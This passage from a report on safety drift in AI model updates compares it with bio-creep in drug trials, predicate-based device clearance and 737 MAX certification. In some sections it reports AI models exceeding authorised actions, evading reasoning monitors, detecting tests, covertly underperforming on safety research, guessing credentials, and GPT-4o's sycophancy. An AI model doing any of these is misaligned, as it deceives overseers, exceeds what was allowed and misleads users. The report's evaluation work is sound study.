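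In the theory of Springer and colleagues, damage grows with the square of the distance a model moves along the sensitive directions, so it accelerates without a sharp threshold. If five updates each moved the model equally far in the same sensitive direction, the total damage after each would be 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 units, so the updates would add 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units.

Guo and colleagues' losses don't follow that progression. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered safety by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points in the first three rounds, a mild acceleration. The losses then shrank to 10.9 and 7.8 points as the model had less safety left to lose. With protection, the losses stayed near two points throughout. This is a loose test of the theory, which concerns the probabilities a model gives to safe answers, not a percentage on a benchmark. Averaging could also hide a collapse that came at a different round in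 each run, but then the runs would have differed widely, and the ordinary ones stayed within a few points of one another.

The one chain with results for every round shows gradual loss, and the evidence for sudden collapse comes mainly from experiments that altered weights at random or trained a model once. Five rounds are too few to rule out a sudden collapse later. Guo and colleagues warn that a longer sequence might run out of directions that don't affect safety, though they saw no sign of this by the fifth round.

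### Successive releases of open models

A new release usually involves much more than fine-tuning. It may have new training data, a new design or a different size, and the developer normally repeats the safety training. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive generations of four open model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers gave all twelve models the same five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions per test and three phrasings of each prompt.

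Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one generation to the next. Random error alone would produce an estimated change of about 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were declines.

| Family and test | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, refusals | 51.6 | 65.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral, truthfulness | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 |
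| Gemma, truthfulness | 44.8 | 35.2 | 29.7 |

Yi's scores for refusals, recognising toxic text and one of the two fairness tests improved at both releases. Gemma's truthfulness score fell by 9.6 points and then by 5.5. Each release would pass a check that allowed a ten-point drop from its predecessor, but the third generation is 15.1 points below the first. Qwen's truthfulness score rose and then fell by more than 26 points, a loss that an incremental check with any plausible margin would catch.

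Fan and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of how drift accumulates. Over two releases, steady steps in one direction would double the average distance, while independent random steps would multiply it by √2, or about 1.41. The average distance between the first and third generations is 10.8 points, which is 1.35 times the single-release average of 8.0. Both changes went in the same direction in only 9 of the 20 combinations of family and test, close to the 10 expected by chance.

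That is close to what independent random steps would produce, but it doesn't rule out a weak pull towards a target. If training removed 30% of the remaining distance each time, as in the earlier example, the ratio would be about 1.30 once the process had settled, and twenty short chains don't provide enough data to distinguish 1.30 from 1.41. Random measurement error also lowers the ratio.

The overall average may also hide a steady trend in a single property. Truthfulness fell by an average of 3.1 points per release, but that figure comes from only eight releases, so a few bad ones could account for it.

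All the models had at most 12 billion weights, and the tests were crude. Four of the five tests were modified versions of established ones, and the two safety tests used labels generated by simple rules. Scores on such tests can change because a new model formats its answers differently.

### Commercial models behind a fixed name

Most people use models that run on a company's servers, where outsiders can't see the weights. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. Facchini asked models from several companies whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Each comparison kept the business proposal the same and varied the founder's gender, origin and university. The audit took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and used a total of 248,400 requests.

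Models consistently gave more money to founders from elite universities, such as Harvard or Oxford. Facchini measured this preference with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. Conventionally, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

OpenAI still offered one of the original models, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name a year later. Its preference for elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, and was 0.38 five weeks later. Its preference for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects indicated a real change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test, which treats each founder name as one observation. The prompts were identical, so something had probably changed on OpenAI's side, but Facchini couldn't tell whether it was the weights or the software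 around them.

The other three original models were no longer available by the same route for the second audit. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the host that served DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from that service. Outsiders could therefore no longer run those versions as a fixed reference.

The successor models kept the preference for elite founders, but its size changed. DeepSeek's rose from 0.24 to 0.77 and changed form. The old model gave elite founders larger sums, while the new one funded them far more often, and the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the old check, on amounts among funded founders, would have seen the gap in amounts shrink from about €30,000 to €9,000.

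Mistral's successor has a stronger preference than its predecessor when measured by Cohen's d, but a weaker one when measured in euros. Cohen's d rose from 0.23 to 0.51, while the average gap fell from about 24,000 to 20,000 euros. Both results are correct because Cohen's d divides the gap by the spread of the investments, and the new model's investments varied much less from one founder to another.

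The preference was positive in all 16 runs, but neither its size nor its change followed a consistent pattern. Some of the movement was instability. GPT-5.6 Sol's value moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, so part of any difference between versions may be noise that a one-day audit can't reveal.

A company can also change what a model does without updating its weights. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports repeated tests of models from ten developers between early October and early November 2026. The tests use 542 prompts written by experts. Some ask for dangerous biological knowledge that a model should refuse to give general users, and others are harmless questions it should answer.

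Most models barely changed in that month. But Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing almost all of the dangerous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. In an earlier comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 46% to 74%. SecureBio attributes the Claude and Grok changes to the filters that block a request before the model's answer reaches the user, and the Gemini change probably had the same cause.

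For Claude, the jump was an improvement because the filter had been blocking legitimate biology questions. Grok's 8.5-point fall could matter as much to a user with bad intentions as a change in the weights would. A check that runs only when the weights change would miss both changes.

### Jumps between neighbouring versions

Some changes are too large to count as slow drift. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released within months of each other in 2026, differ sharply in several ways. For example, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its instructions authorise. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

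Other measures got worse in the same update. OpenAI's safety overview rates Astra as less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but also reports that Astra could evade the company's monitors of its written reasoning when testers told it to. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of the model less informative. The fall from 48% to 0% may therefore overstate the improvement in real use.

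OpenAI described another change between these two versions in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. On comparable programming tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as research to make AI more capable. It did not tell users it was doing worse on the safety tasks. Sol had shown almost no gap.

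The choice of baseline matters less for a jump like this than for slow drift. Sol had almost no gap, so comparing Astra with Sol would expose the problem as clearly as comparing it with any older model. The same was true in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In such cases an evaluator needs a test for the relevant behaviour, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed that behaviour in Astra.

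OpenAI found that the gap between Sol and Astra grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, so successive training snapshots may have differed from one another by much less than Astra differed from Sol. A developer that compared each snapshot only with the one before could have approved all of them, even with the right test.

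## Medical devices and aircraft approved by comparison with a predecessor

For decades, regulators have approved drugs, medical devices and aircraft by comparing them with earlier products. Some of the resulting chains of versions are much longer than any in the experiments on language models, and in some cases researchers or investigators counted the people harmed.

### Drug trials and the origin of "bio-creep"

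A non-inferiority trial compares a new drug with an established one, usually because doctors can't ethically give a placebo to patients with a dangerous disease. Researchers must then infer from older studies that the new drug is better than no treatment. In *Non-inferiority trials*, D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) described "biocreep", a term already in use, in which a slightly inferior drug could become the comparison for the next trial, and so on until the comparison drugs are no better than a placebo. They thought this was easy to prevent by always testing against the best available drug.

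Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, calculated how much worse a new drug can be and still pass a trial with a lenient margin. Suppose an established antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and a trial of 300 patients has a margin of 15 percentage points. A new drug can pass with a measured cure rate up to 5.9 points lower, and a drug that truly leaves 30% of patients uncured instead of 20% passes 18% of the time. If three generations of drugs each measured 5.9 points worse than the one before, the cure rate would fall from 80% to about 62%. With a margin of 10 points, the trial would need 672 patients, and the new drug's measured cure rate could be at most 3.9 points lower.

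Fleming's main example is a series of drugs for patients with fever and too few white blood cells, who may have hidden fungal infections. Regulators approved the original drug in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which did not reliably show a benefit. In a non-inferiority trial, the original drug and its successor both had a 49% success rate. The next candidate, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for that successor. In 2001 an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the evidence inadequate, but voriconazole would have passed if the non-inferiority margin had been 15 percentage points.

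The successor's rate fell from 49% to 30.1% between the two trials, partly because the researchers had changed the definition of persistent fever. AI developers who replace a test suite between releases likewise can't tell how much of a change in score comes from the new test.

Fleming's example is a near miss, since the committee did not accept the weaker drug. In *Secondary Analysis of a Systematic Review*, Komorowski, Bai and colleagues examined 32 non-inferiority trials of antifungal drugs and concluded that the risk of this kind of erosion was uncommon, though their sample was small and many of the trials were open to bias. Fleming was more worried about antibiotics for ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA had approved more than a dozen for each after generations of non-inferiority trials, and some of them may not help patients.

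### How often bio-creep occurs in simulations

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated sequences of eleven trials with 500 patients in each group. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and the true rate of the outcome, such as death, was 1.5 times as high on the placebo as on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new drug with the approved drug that had the best estimated effect. A new drug passed if the data showed that it kept at least half of the approved drug's benefit.

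They ran each sequence 1,000 times in nine settings, which differed in how good the new drugs tended to be and how much they varied. They counted a drug as ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.1 times the rate with the drug, and as harmful if it was worse than the placebo. The table gives the highest rates they found across the settings when each trial stopped after 100 outcomes.

| Condition | Sequences that approved an ineffective drug | Sequences that approved a harmful drug |
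|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays the same in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who respond varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| The share who respond falls steadily, from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and the test ignores uncertainty about the older drug's effect | 48% | 36% |

Bio-creep was therefore rare as long as the older drug still worked as well as it had in its own trial, a condition statisticians call the *constancy assumption*. If fewer patients respond to the old drug, matching it is weak evidence that a new drug works. Larger trials helped much less when the assumption failed. Increasing the number of outcomes from 100 to 500 cut the highest rate of ineffective approvals from 6.0% to 1.0% when drugs' effects were constant, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when the share of patients who responded was falling.

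In most of Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the current standard. When they instead made new drugs slightly worse than the current standard on average, ineffective drugs passed in 23% of sequences in one setting where none had passed before. The share of patients who responded was also falling in that setting. This variation is closer to how developers update AI models, because an updated language model starts from the current model's weights, so its quality depends on the current model's. Whether updates make the model worse on average depends on the training, and in Guo and colleagues' five-round experiment every update made it worse.

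Trial sequences that led to the approval of an ineffective drug had also usually started with a larger chance overestimate of the first drug's benefit than the others had. The rule required new drugs to keep half of the estimated benefit, so an exaggerated estimate made the later tests easier to pass. The ineffective drug was typically approved around the ninth trial.

*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) was less reassuring, finding that the risk can be great even if the older drug's effect stays constant. The two studies probably differ largely because they define failure differently. The 2015 study counted a drug as harmful if it kept too little of the standard drug's effect, for example a pneumonia antibiotic meaningfully worse than the best one available. A drug can fail that test and still be far better than a placebo. An auditor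 of AI models needs the stricter definition, because a model can become much less safe than the certified version long before it is as bad as a model with no safety training.

The 2015 study identified three causes that trial designers can control: which drug they compare against, how wide the margin is, and bias in the estimate of the older drug's effect. Poorly run trials add to the risk. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

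### What drug regulators changed

The FDA used to accept margins of 10, 15 or 20 points for infection drugs, with the widest margins for conditions with the lowest cure rates. It later withdrew this scale, and 10 points became the common recommendation. D'Agostino and colleagues attribute the stricter approach to concern about biocreep. Narrower margins require larger trials. If both drugs succeed in 70% of patients, narrowing the margin from 15 points to 10 raises the number of patients needed from about 400 to about 900, which may be impossible to recruit for a rare infection.

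American and European regulators now set the non-inferiority margin at the narrower of two limits. One protects part of the established drug's effect over a placebo, typically at least half, and the other is the largest loss that doctors would accept. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes these limits and concludes that margins do not prevent an average decline in treatment effects.

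The first limit links each trial to a comparison with no treatment, but the evidence for that comparison can be very old. The trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development reports that for skin infections the FDA relies on a 1937 study that compared early antibacterial drugs with ultraviolet light. Repeating such a study with untreated patients would be unethical. *A victim of its own progress* similarly proposes that margins for migraine drugs should rest partly on the original placebo trials, not only on the latest comparison between two drugs.

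AI developers have an advantage over drug researchers, who mostly have to assume that the older drug's effect has stayed the same. A frozen copy of the certified model doesn't change, and anyone who has the weights can run it on today's prompts. If users have invented new ways to get around refusals, evaluators can test the certified model against them instead of assuming that its old score still holds.

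The speed of updates puts AI developers at a disadvantage. The three generations of antifungal drugs took about three decades, while Cursor could release three versions of its coding model in fifteen hours.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Medical devices can enter the US market through *510(k) clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, its *predicate*. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, so the chain of comparisons can go back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the system.

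Congress intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data, but let some use 510(k) temporarily until the FDA either reclassified them or required premarket approval. Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket, were still using 510(k) in 2012.

The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) traces the implant's predecessors in FDA records and finds 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 socket components.

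The chain ended with three metal hips used before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) recounts that surgeons had stopped using them long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other implants. Each of the ASR XL's main features had a precedent in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate".

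In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had replaced about 13% of ASR XL hip implants within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in August 2010. The implants can release chromium into the blood. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) describes patients who may end up in a wheelchair or die after further operations.

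The original model in the earlier twelve-update example was good, but nobody had established that the original devices here were safe, so comparing the ASR XL directly with the McKee-Farrar hip would not have helped. A fixed reference is useful only if it was itself audited well. The split predicate also has a likely equivalent in AI, where a developer might test a new training method, web browser access and a longer memory separately, each on a different version, and then release a model that has all three.

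A chain of comparisons can also continue from a version its maker has withdrawn. A device could serve as a predicate after a voluntary recall, unless the FDA had formally removed it or a court had ruled against it. The AI equivalent would be measuring a new version against one the developer had rolled back.

In 2016 the FDA stopped allowing metal-on-metal total hips onto the market by comparison with a predecessor. Since May of that year, manufacturers have needed premarket approval to sell them, and according to the FDA no such hip has it in the United States. The FDA changed the rule only for this type of device, so others can still reach the market through long chains of predicates. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of biocreep in stents and heart valves because manufacturers may test each generation only against the one before.

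Registries detected the failing hips because a repeat operation is easy to count. The Australian registry showed the problem within nine months. AI companies can record how often a model refuses a test prompt, but no registry records what happened after a model gave someone harmful help. However, a developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers in minutes, while a recalled hip stays in the patient until a surgeon removes it.

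### Medical AI that may change after approval

Manufacturers also modify devices that the FDA has already cleared, and most small changes don't need a new submission. FDA guidance from 2017 tells manufacturers to compare each modified device with the version in its most recent clearance, considering all the changes since then together. Several minor changes can therefore add up to one that needs a new 510(k). The most recently cleared version is a fixed reference until the next clearance, which moves the reference forward and rests on another comparison with a predicate instead of a full audit.

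For software that learns, the FDA at first approved only "locked" algorithms and required a separate review for each later update. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, notes that a locked algorithm can become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. A rule that prevents every update would therefore not stop a model's performance from drifting.

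The FDA lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a device. It finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a further submission. Changes outside the plan may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

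Under the guidance, the manufacturer's impact assessment for the plan should compare the device after each modification with the unmodified device, and should also assess the combined effect of all the modifications. The 2022 law that authorised these plans requires other manufacturers that want to use the device as a predicate to compare theirs with the version the FDA cleared, not a version changed under the plan. This prevents a chain of automatic updates from becoming the starting point for a new chain of clearances.

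However, the manufacturer writes the impact assessment before making the changes, so it is a forecast. The protection depends on how narrow the plan is and how strict its tests are. Feng and colleagues, whose simulation of approval rules showed bio-creep in medical software, noted that the FDA's earlier proposal would give companies a reason to list as wide a range of changes as the agency allowed.

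Plans of this kind suit a device with one purpose and a few measurable results. Feng and colleagues cite ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. In its maker's test on images that specialists had assessed, it caught 87% of the cases and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. A general chatbot has no comparably short list of results to measure, and its developer could hardly specify in advance everything the next round of training will change.

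Even in medicine, the correct answer may be hard to observe. For a blood test that predicts cancer, the diagnosis may come months later, and the test result can change what doctors do. AI auditors face a similar difficulty with rare misuse, because a safeguard that works prevents the event that would have shown whether it was needed.

### Aircraft certificates that last for decades

An aircraft design needs a *type certificate*, which a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues after finding that the design meets the safety rules. When a manufacturer develops a new version, it can usually apply to amend the existing certificate. The FAA requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the agency would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again.

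Under the *changed product rule*, which the FAA adopted in 2000, the changed aircraft must in principle meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change, not those of the original certificate. Older rules can still apply if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the new rules would be impractical or add little to safety. In deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with all earlier relevant design changes. This requirement is meant to stop manufacturers from dividing a large redesign into small steps, but the rule sets no numerical limit on the total change.

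The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967. The MAX's larger engines affected how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people.

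The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product process, and that the process worked for individual changes. But it found that the process did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or how pilots respond. The panel recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft and setting criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards.

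Two other FAA decisions about the 737 MAX relied on an earlier version of the aircraft or its software. The FAA decided what training pilots needed by comparing the MAX with the previous generation of 737, and accepted a short course without a simulator session. During flight testing, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, so that one activation could move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the increase, so their approval was based on the earlier version of the software.

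Blaming the crashes on the amended certificate alone would be too simple. A completely new aircraft could also have had software that relied on one sensor, and poor communication would have been dangerous under any rule. The panel made the narrower finding that even when a process requires regulators to consider earlier changes, reviewers can miss the combined effect if they mostly examine the parts one by one.

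In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA two years to act on how it amends type certificates, so that it evaluates each change as part of the whole aircraft. The law also required the agency to decide how far features such as a new flight control system should rule out an amended certificate. Before the MAX could return to service, the FAA required MCAS to compare two sensors and pilots to train in a simulator.

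Aircraft are probably the closest match to AI models in complexity, but the certification exception for unaffected parts has no obvious equivalent for AI models. An engineer can often show that new engines don't affect the cabin doors, so the doors keep their old approval. A language model has no such clearly separate parts. Training it for an unrelated task can weaken its refusals, so the developer has to measure them again.

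## Checking each update against the previous version

The simplest way to check an update is to compare it with the version people already use. This incremental check is quick and good at catching faults that a single update introduced.

### The check, step by step

The evaluator first freezes the current version by saving an exact copy of its weights and of every setting that affects its behaviour. Settings are easy to get wrong. For example, a changed default led Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to test their security, to report some Claude results as "without thinking" when the models had reasoned before answering. Anthropic corrected the error in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

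Auditors then run the same tests on both versions. *RADE* recommends a permanent set of prompts plus a fresh set that reflects how requests have changed. The permanent set shows whether an old fault has come back, and the fresh one makes it harder for a developer to train towards the test.

Giving both versions the same prompts also reduces noise, because close relatives treat most prompts alike. Suppose the old version refuses 98% of 10,000 harmful prompts and the new one 97.6%, and they differ on only 100 prompts, 70 for the worse and 30 for the better. The standard error of the 0.4-point loss is then

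√(70 + 30 − 40²/10,000)/10,000 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.10 points. If each version had answered its own separate set of prompts, the error would have been 0.21 points.

A candidate that does well on these tests usually enters an *A/B test*, in which a small, randomly chosen group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. The developer compares ratings and usage between the groups. Some developers also compare the two models' internals. The developer then approves or rejects the update, and may roll back to the frozen copy if problems appear after release.

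A developer can make the check stricter by declaring beforehand what the update is supposed to change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes a certificate for which the developer commits to a region of behaviour before training, and the test measures how often the old and new models make different decisions outside that region. If an update should only improve tax advice, a changed answer about medication counts against it, even if the new answer is better. The statistics stay valid even if the evaluator looks at the results as they arrive and stops early.

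### What a close relative makes easier

When a small update introduces a fault, there are few possible causes. A developer who keeps every version can also search them for the update responsible, as programmers do with old versions of their code. If a fault is present after 32 updates but was absent at the start, the developer tests the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and finds the update in five tests. This works for a fault that arrived in one update and stayed, but not for slow drift, which no single update causes.

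The evaluator also has less to read, because the two versions share most of the changes that the developer intended. *RADE* treats a changed outcome as a request to inspect, since it may well be an improvement. If an update changes 1% of outcomes on 10,000 prompts, the evaluator has 100 to inspect. After twelve such updates, a comparison with the original could turn up as many as 1,200, most of which somebody has already inspected and accepted.

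The previous version is also still available, and users' tools already work with it. A certified model from a year ago may be safer, but it may lack features that customers now depend on, so it makes a poor emergency replacement.

Finally, checking against the previous version makes each improvement the new standard. Gray Swan tested how well models resist instructions hidden in the files and web pages they read. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 1.0% against its successor, Fable 5.1. If the next version scored 4%, it would improve on Fable 5 but fail a check that allowed a margin of two points over Fable 5.1. A developer could still lose the gain gradually, in steps smaller than the margin.

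Comparing a model with its previous version can't reveal faults that both share. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began with a login screen but supplied no password. Every production Claude model it tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in 100% of the tasks, so the versions did not differ. Anthropic discovered the problem when it read training records and saw that some exercises had been rewarding the behaviour.

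### Comparing the models' internals

Tests detect only the behaviours that someone thought to test for. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a competition called the Auditing Games, in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a reward model, and some failed even after tens of hours. *Model diffing* tries to narrow the search by comparing two models' internals to find out what an update changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to version control, which lets programmers review the changed lines instead of the whole program. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) similarly argues that studying only the changes could be easier than analysing a full model.

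One common tool is the *crosscoder*. It breaks the activations of two models into a shared dictionary of *features*, patterns that ideally each correspond to a concept, such as apologising or risky investments. For each feature it learns one vector per model, and the length of the vector shows roughly how strongly the feature figures in that model. The comparison then comes down to a ratio:

R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_new‖ + ‖d_old‖).

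A value near 1 means only the new model has the feature, a value near 0 means only the old model has it, and 0.5 means they share it equally.

Small updates are a problem for this method. A crosscoder learns by reconstructing both models' activations from a limited number of features at a time, so it favours common features that both models share. A rare feature may control an important new behaviour but barely improve the reconstruction.

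*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to deal with this. The researchers subtracted the old model's activations from the new one's and made the crosscoder predict the difference using only features outside a reserved shared set. They also had each model answer 100,000 everyday prompts and ran both models on all the answers, which revealed differences that the prompts alone would not have.

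The researchers tested the method on ten models with one to nine billion weights, each fine-tuned to have a known quirk. Some treated a false fact as true, one concealed a secret word, and others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. For each model, the researchers strengthened or weakened the three features with the most lopsided ratios while the model generated text. In every type of test model, this produced or suppressed the trained behaviour. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects. A simpler method, which averages the activation differences on unrelated text, did about as well as the new method.

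These results are encouraging, but the test cases may be easy. *Diff Mining* cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect and therefore poor stand-ins for real auditing. A commercial update mixes many kinds of training data and has no single quirk to find.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare unrelated models. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When they weakened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. In another pair of models, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they hadn't known to look for. But most of the features the crosscoder flagged as unique to one model did not reflect any meaningful difference in behaviour. When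 they trained the crosscoder three times from different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, while a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two of the three.

Diffing is easier between closely related models because their activations have the same layout, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's. To compare unrelated models, Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to match up text that each model splits into tokens differently, then learn a common space for both. Some methods require the earlier version itself. The audit in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) subtracts a trusted earlier version's weights from the updated model's and scores whether the difference looks more like the result of training on harmful answers or on harmless ones. The auditor doesn't have to run the model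 or see its training data.

However, closely related models suit diffing best when the tool is built to detect small changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken's own method had trouble in early experiments on a model and its fine-tuned copy, and Kassem and colleagues needed a special design for the same situation.

### Whether a chain of comparisons can replace a direct one

For test scores, checks against the previous version can reveal cumulative drift if evaluators keep the measurements and add them up. When every version takes the same fixed test and the same judge marks it, the changes add up exactly to the total change from the original. If evaluators use fresh prompts for every comparison, the errors add up as well. In the earlier example, twelve updates lowered a refusal rate by 4.8 points. If evaluators drew 10,000 new prompts for each model at each comparison, the standard error of the summed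 loss would be about 1.0 points, compared with 0.29 for one direct comparison, so the loss would still be clear. Incremental checks miss it because evaluators record only that each update passed, not how much the rate changed.

The sum also stops making sense if the test changes along the way. Anthropic recently updated a test of virology knowledge. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider such differences meaningful for its risk assessment, and it scored the older models again on the new test, which keeps scores comparable from one model to the next. A developer who skipped that step could mistake a change in the test for a change of 0.03 or 0.04 in the model's score, or the reverse.

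A certificate for an update with a declared region covers only behaviour outside that region, so after twelve updates with twelve different regions, only behaviour outside all of them has been covered every time. Even there, the small changes that each certificate allowed can add up.

Model diffs are worse suited to chaining. Suppose a feature's vector grows by 10% with every update. Each comparison gives a ratio of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, so the feature looks shared. After twenty updates the vector is 6.7 times its original length, and the ratio against the original is 0.87. For comparison, the 500 features that a standard crosscoder tied most closely to Llama in Jiralerspong and Bricken's work averaged 0.89. The example is hypothetical, since neither they nor Kassem and colleagues followed one model through several updates. But it suggests that a developer who relies on diffing should sometimes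 run it against the certified model too, even though that comparison will be harder to interpret.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a release check at a large AI company is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The new version showed *sycophancy*, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI explained how the update passed its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

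OpenAI had tested the candidate offline on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests, which could block a release, focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked with the model. Finally, a small group of users tried it in an A/B test, and OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage.

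The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests used to decide releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting it, since people tend to like being agreed with. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training, so the same kind of rating helped to train the model and then to evaluate it.

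Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the numbers instead and released the update.

The new reward was one of several changes, along with better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles the hip implant whose features each had a precedent but had never appeared together. The difference is that OpenAI did test the combined model, though it had no test for sycophancy.

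The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's tests missed a single sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so it's a mistake to cite this case as an example of slow drift. Going back one version gave users a more balanced model. Comparing the update with the original GPT-4o of May 2024 would not have caught the problem either if OpenAI had used the same tests. However, OpenAI had made five earlier major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and without a release test for sycophancy, it had no regular measurement of whether those had also made the model more sycophantic.

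OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even small changes. Most of these measures expand what the check covers, which is the right remedy for a missing test, but they don't change the baseline used for comparison.

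Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught the sycophancy. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A reviewer would still have had to pick out the sycophancy feature from many meaningless ones and take it more seriously than the favourable ratings.

### Which earlier models system cards use

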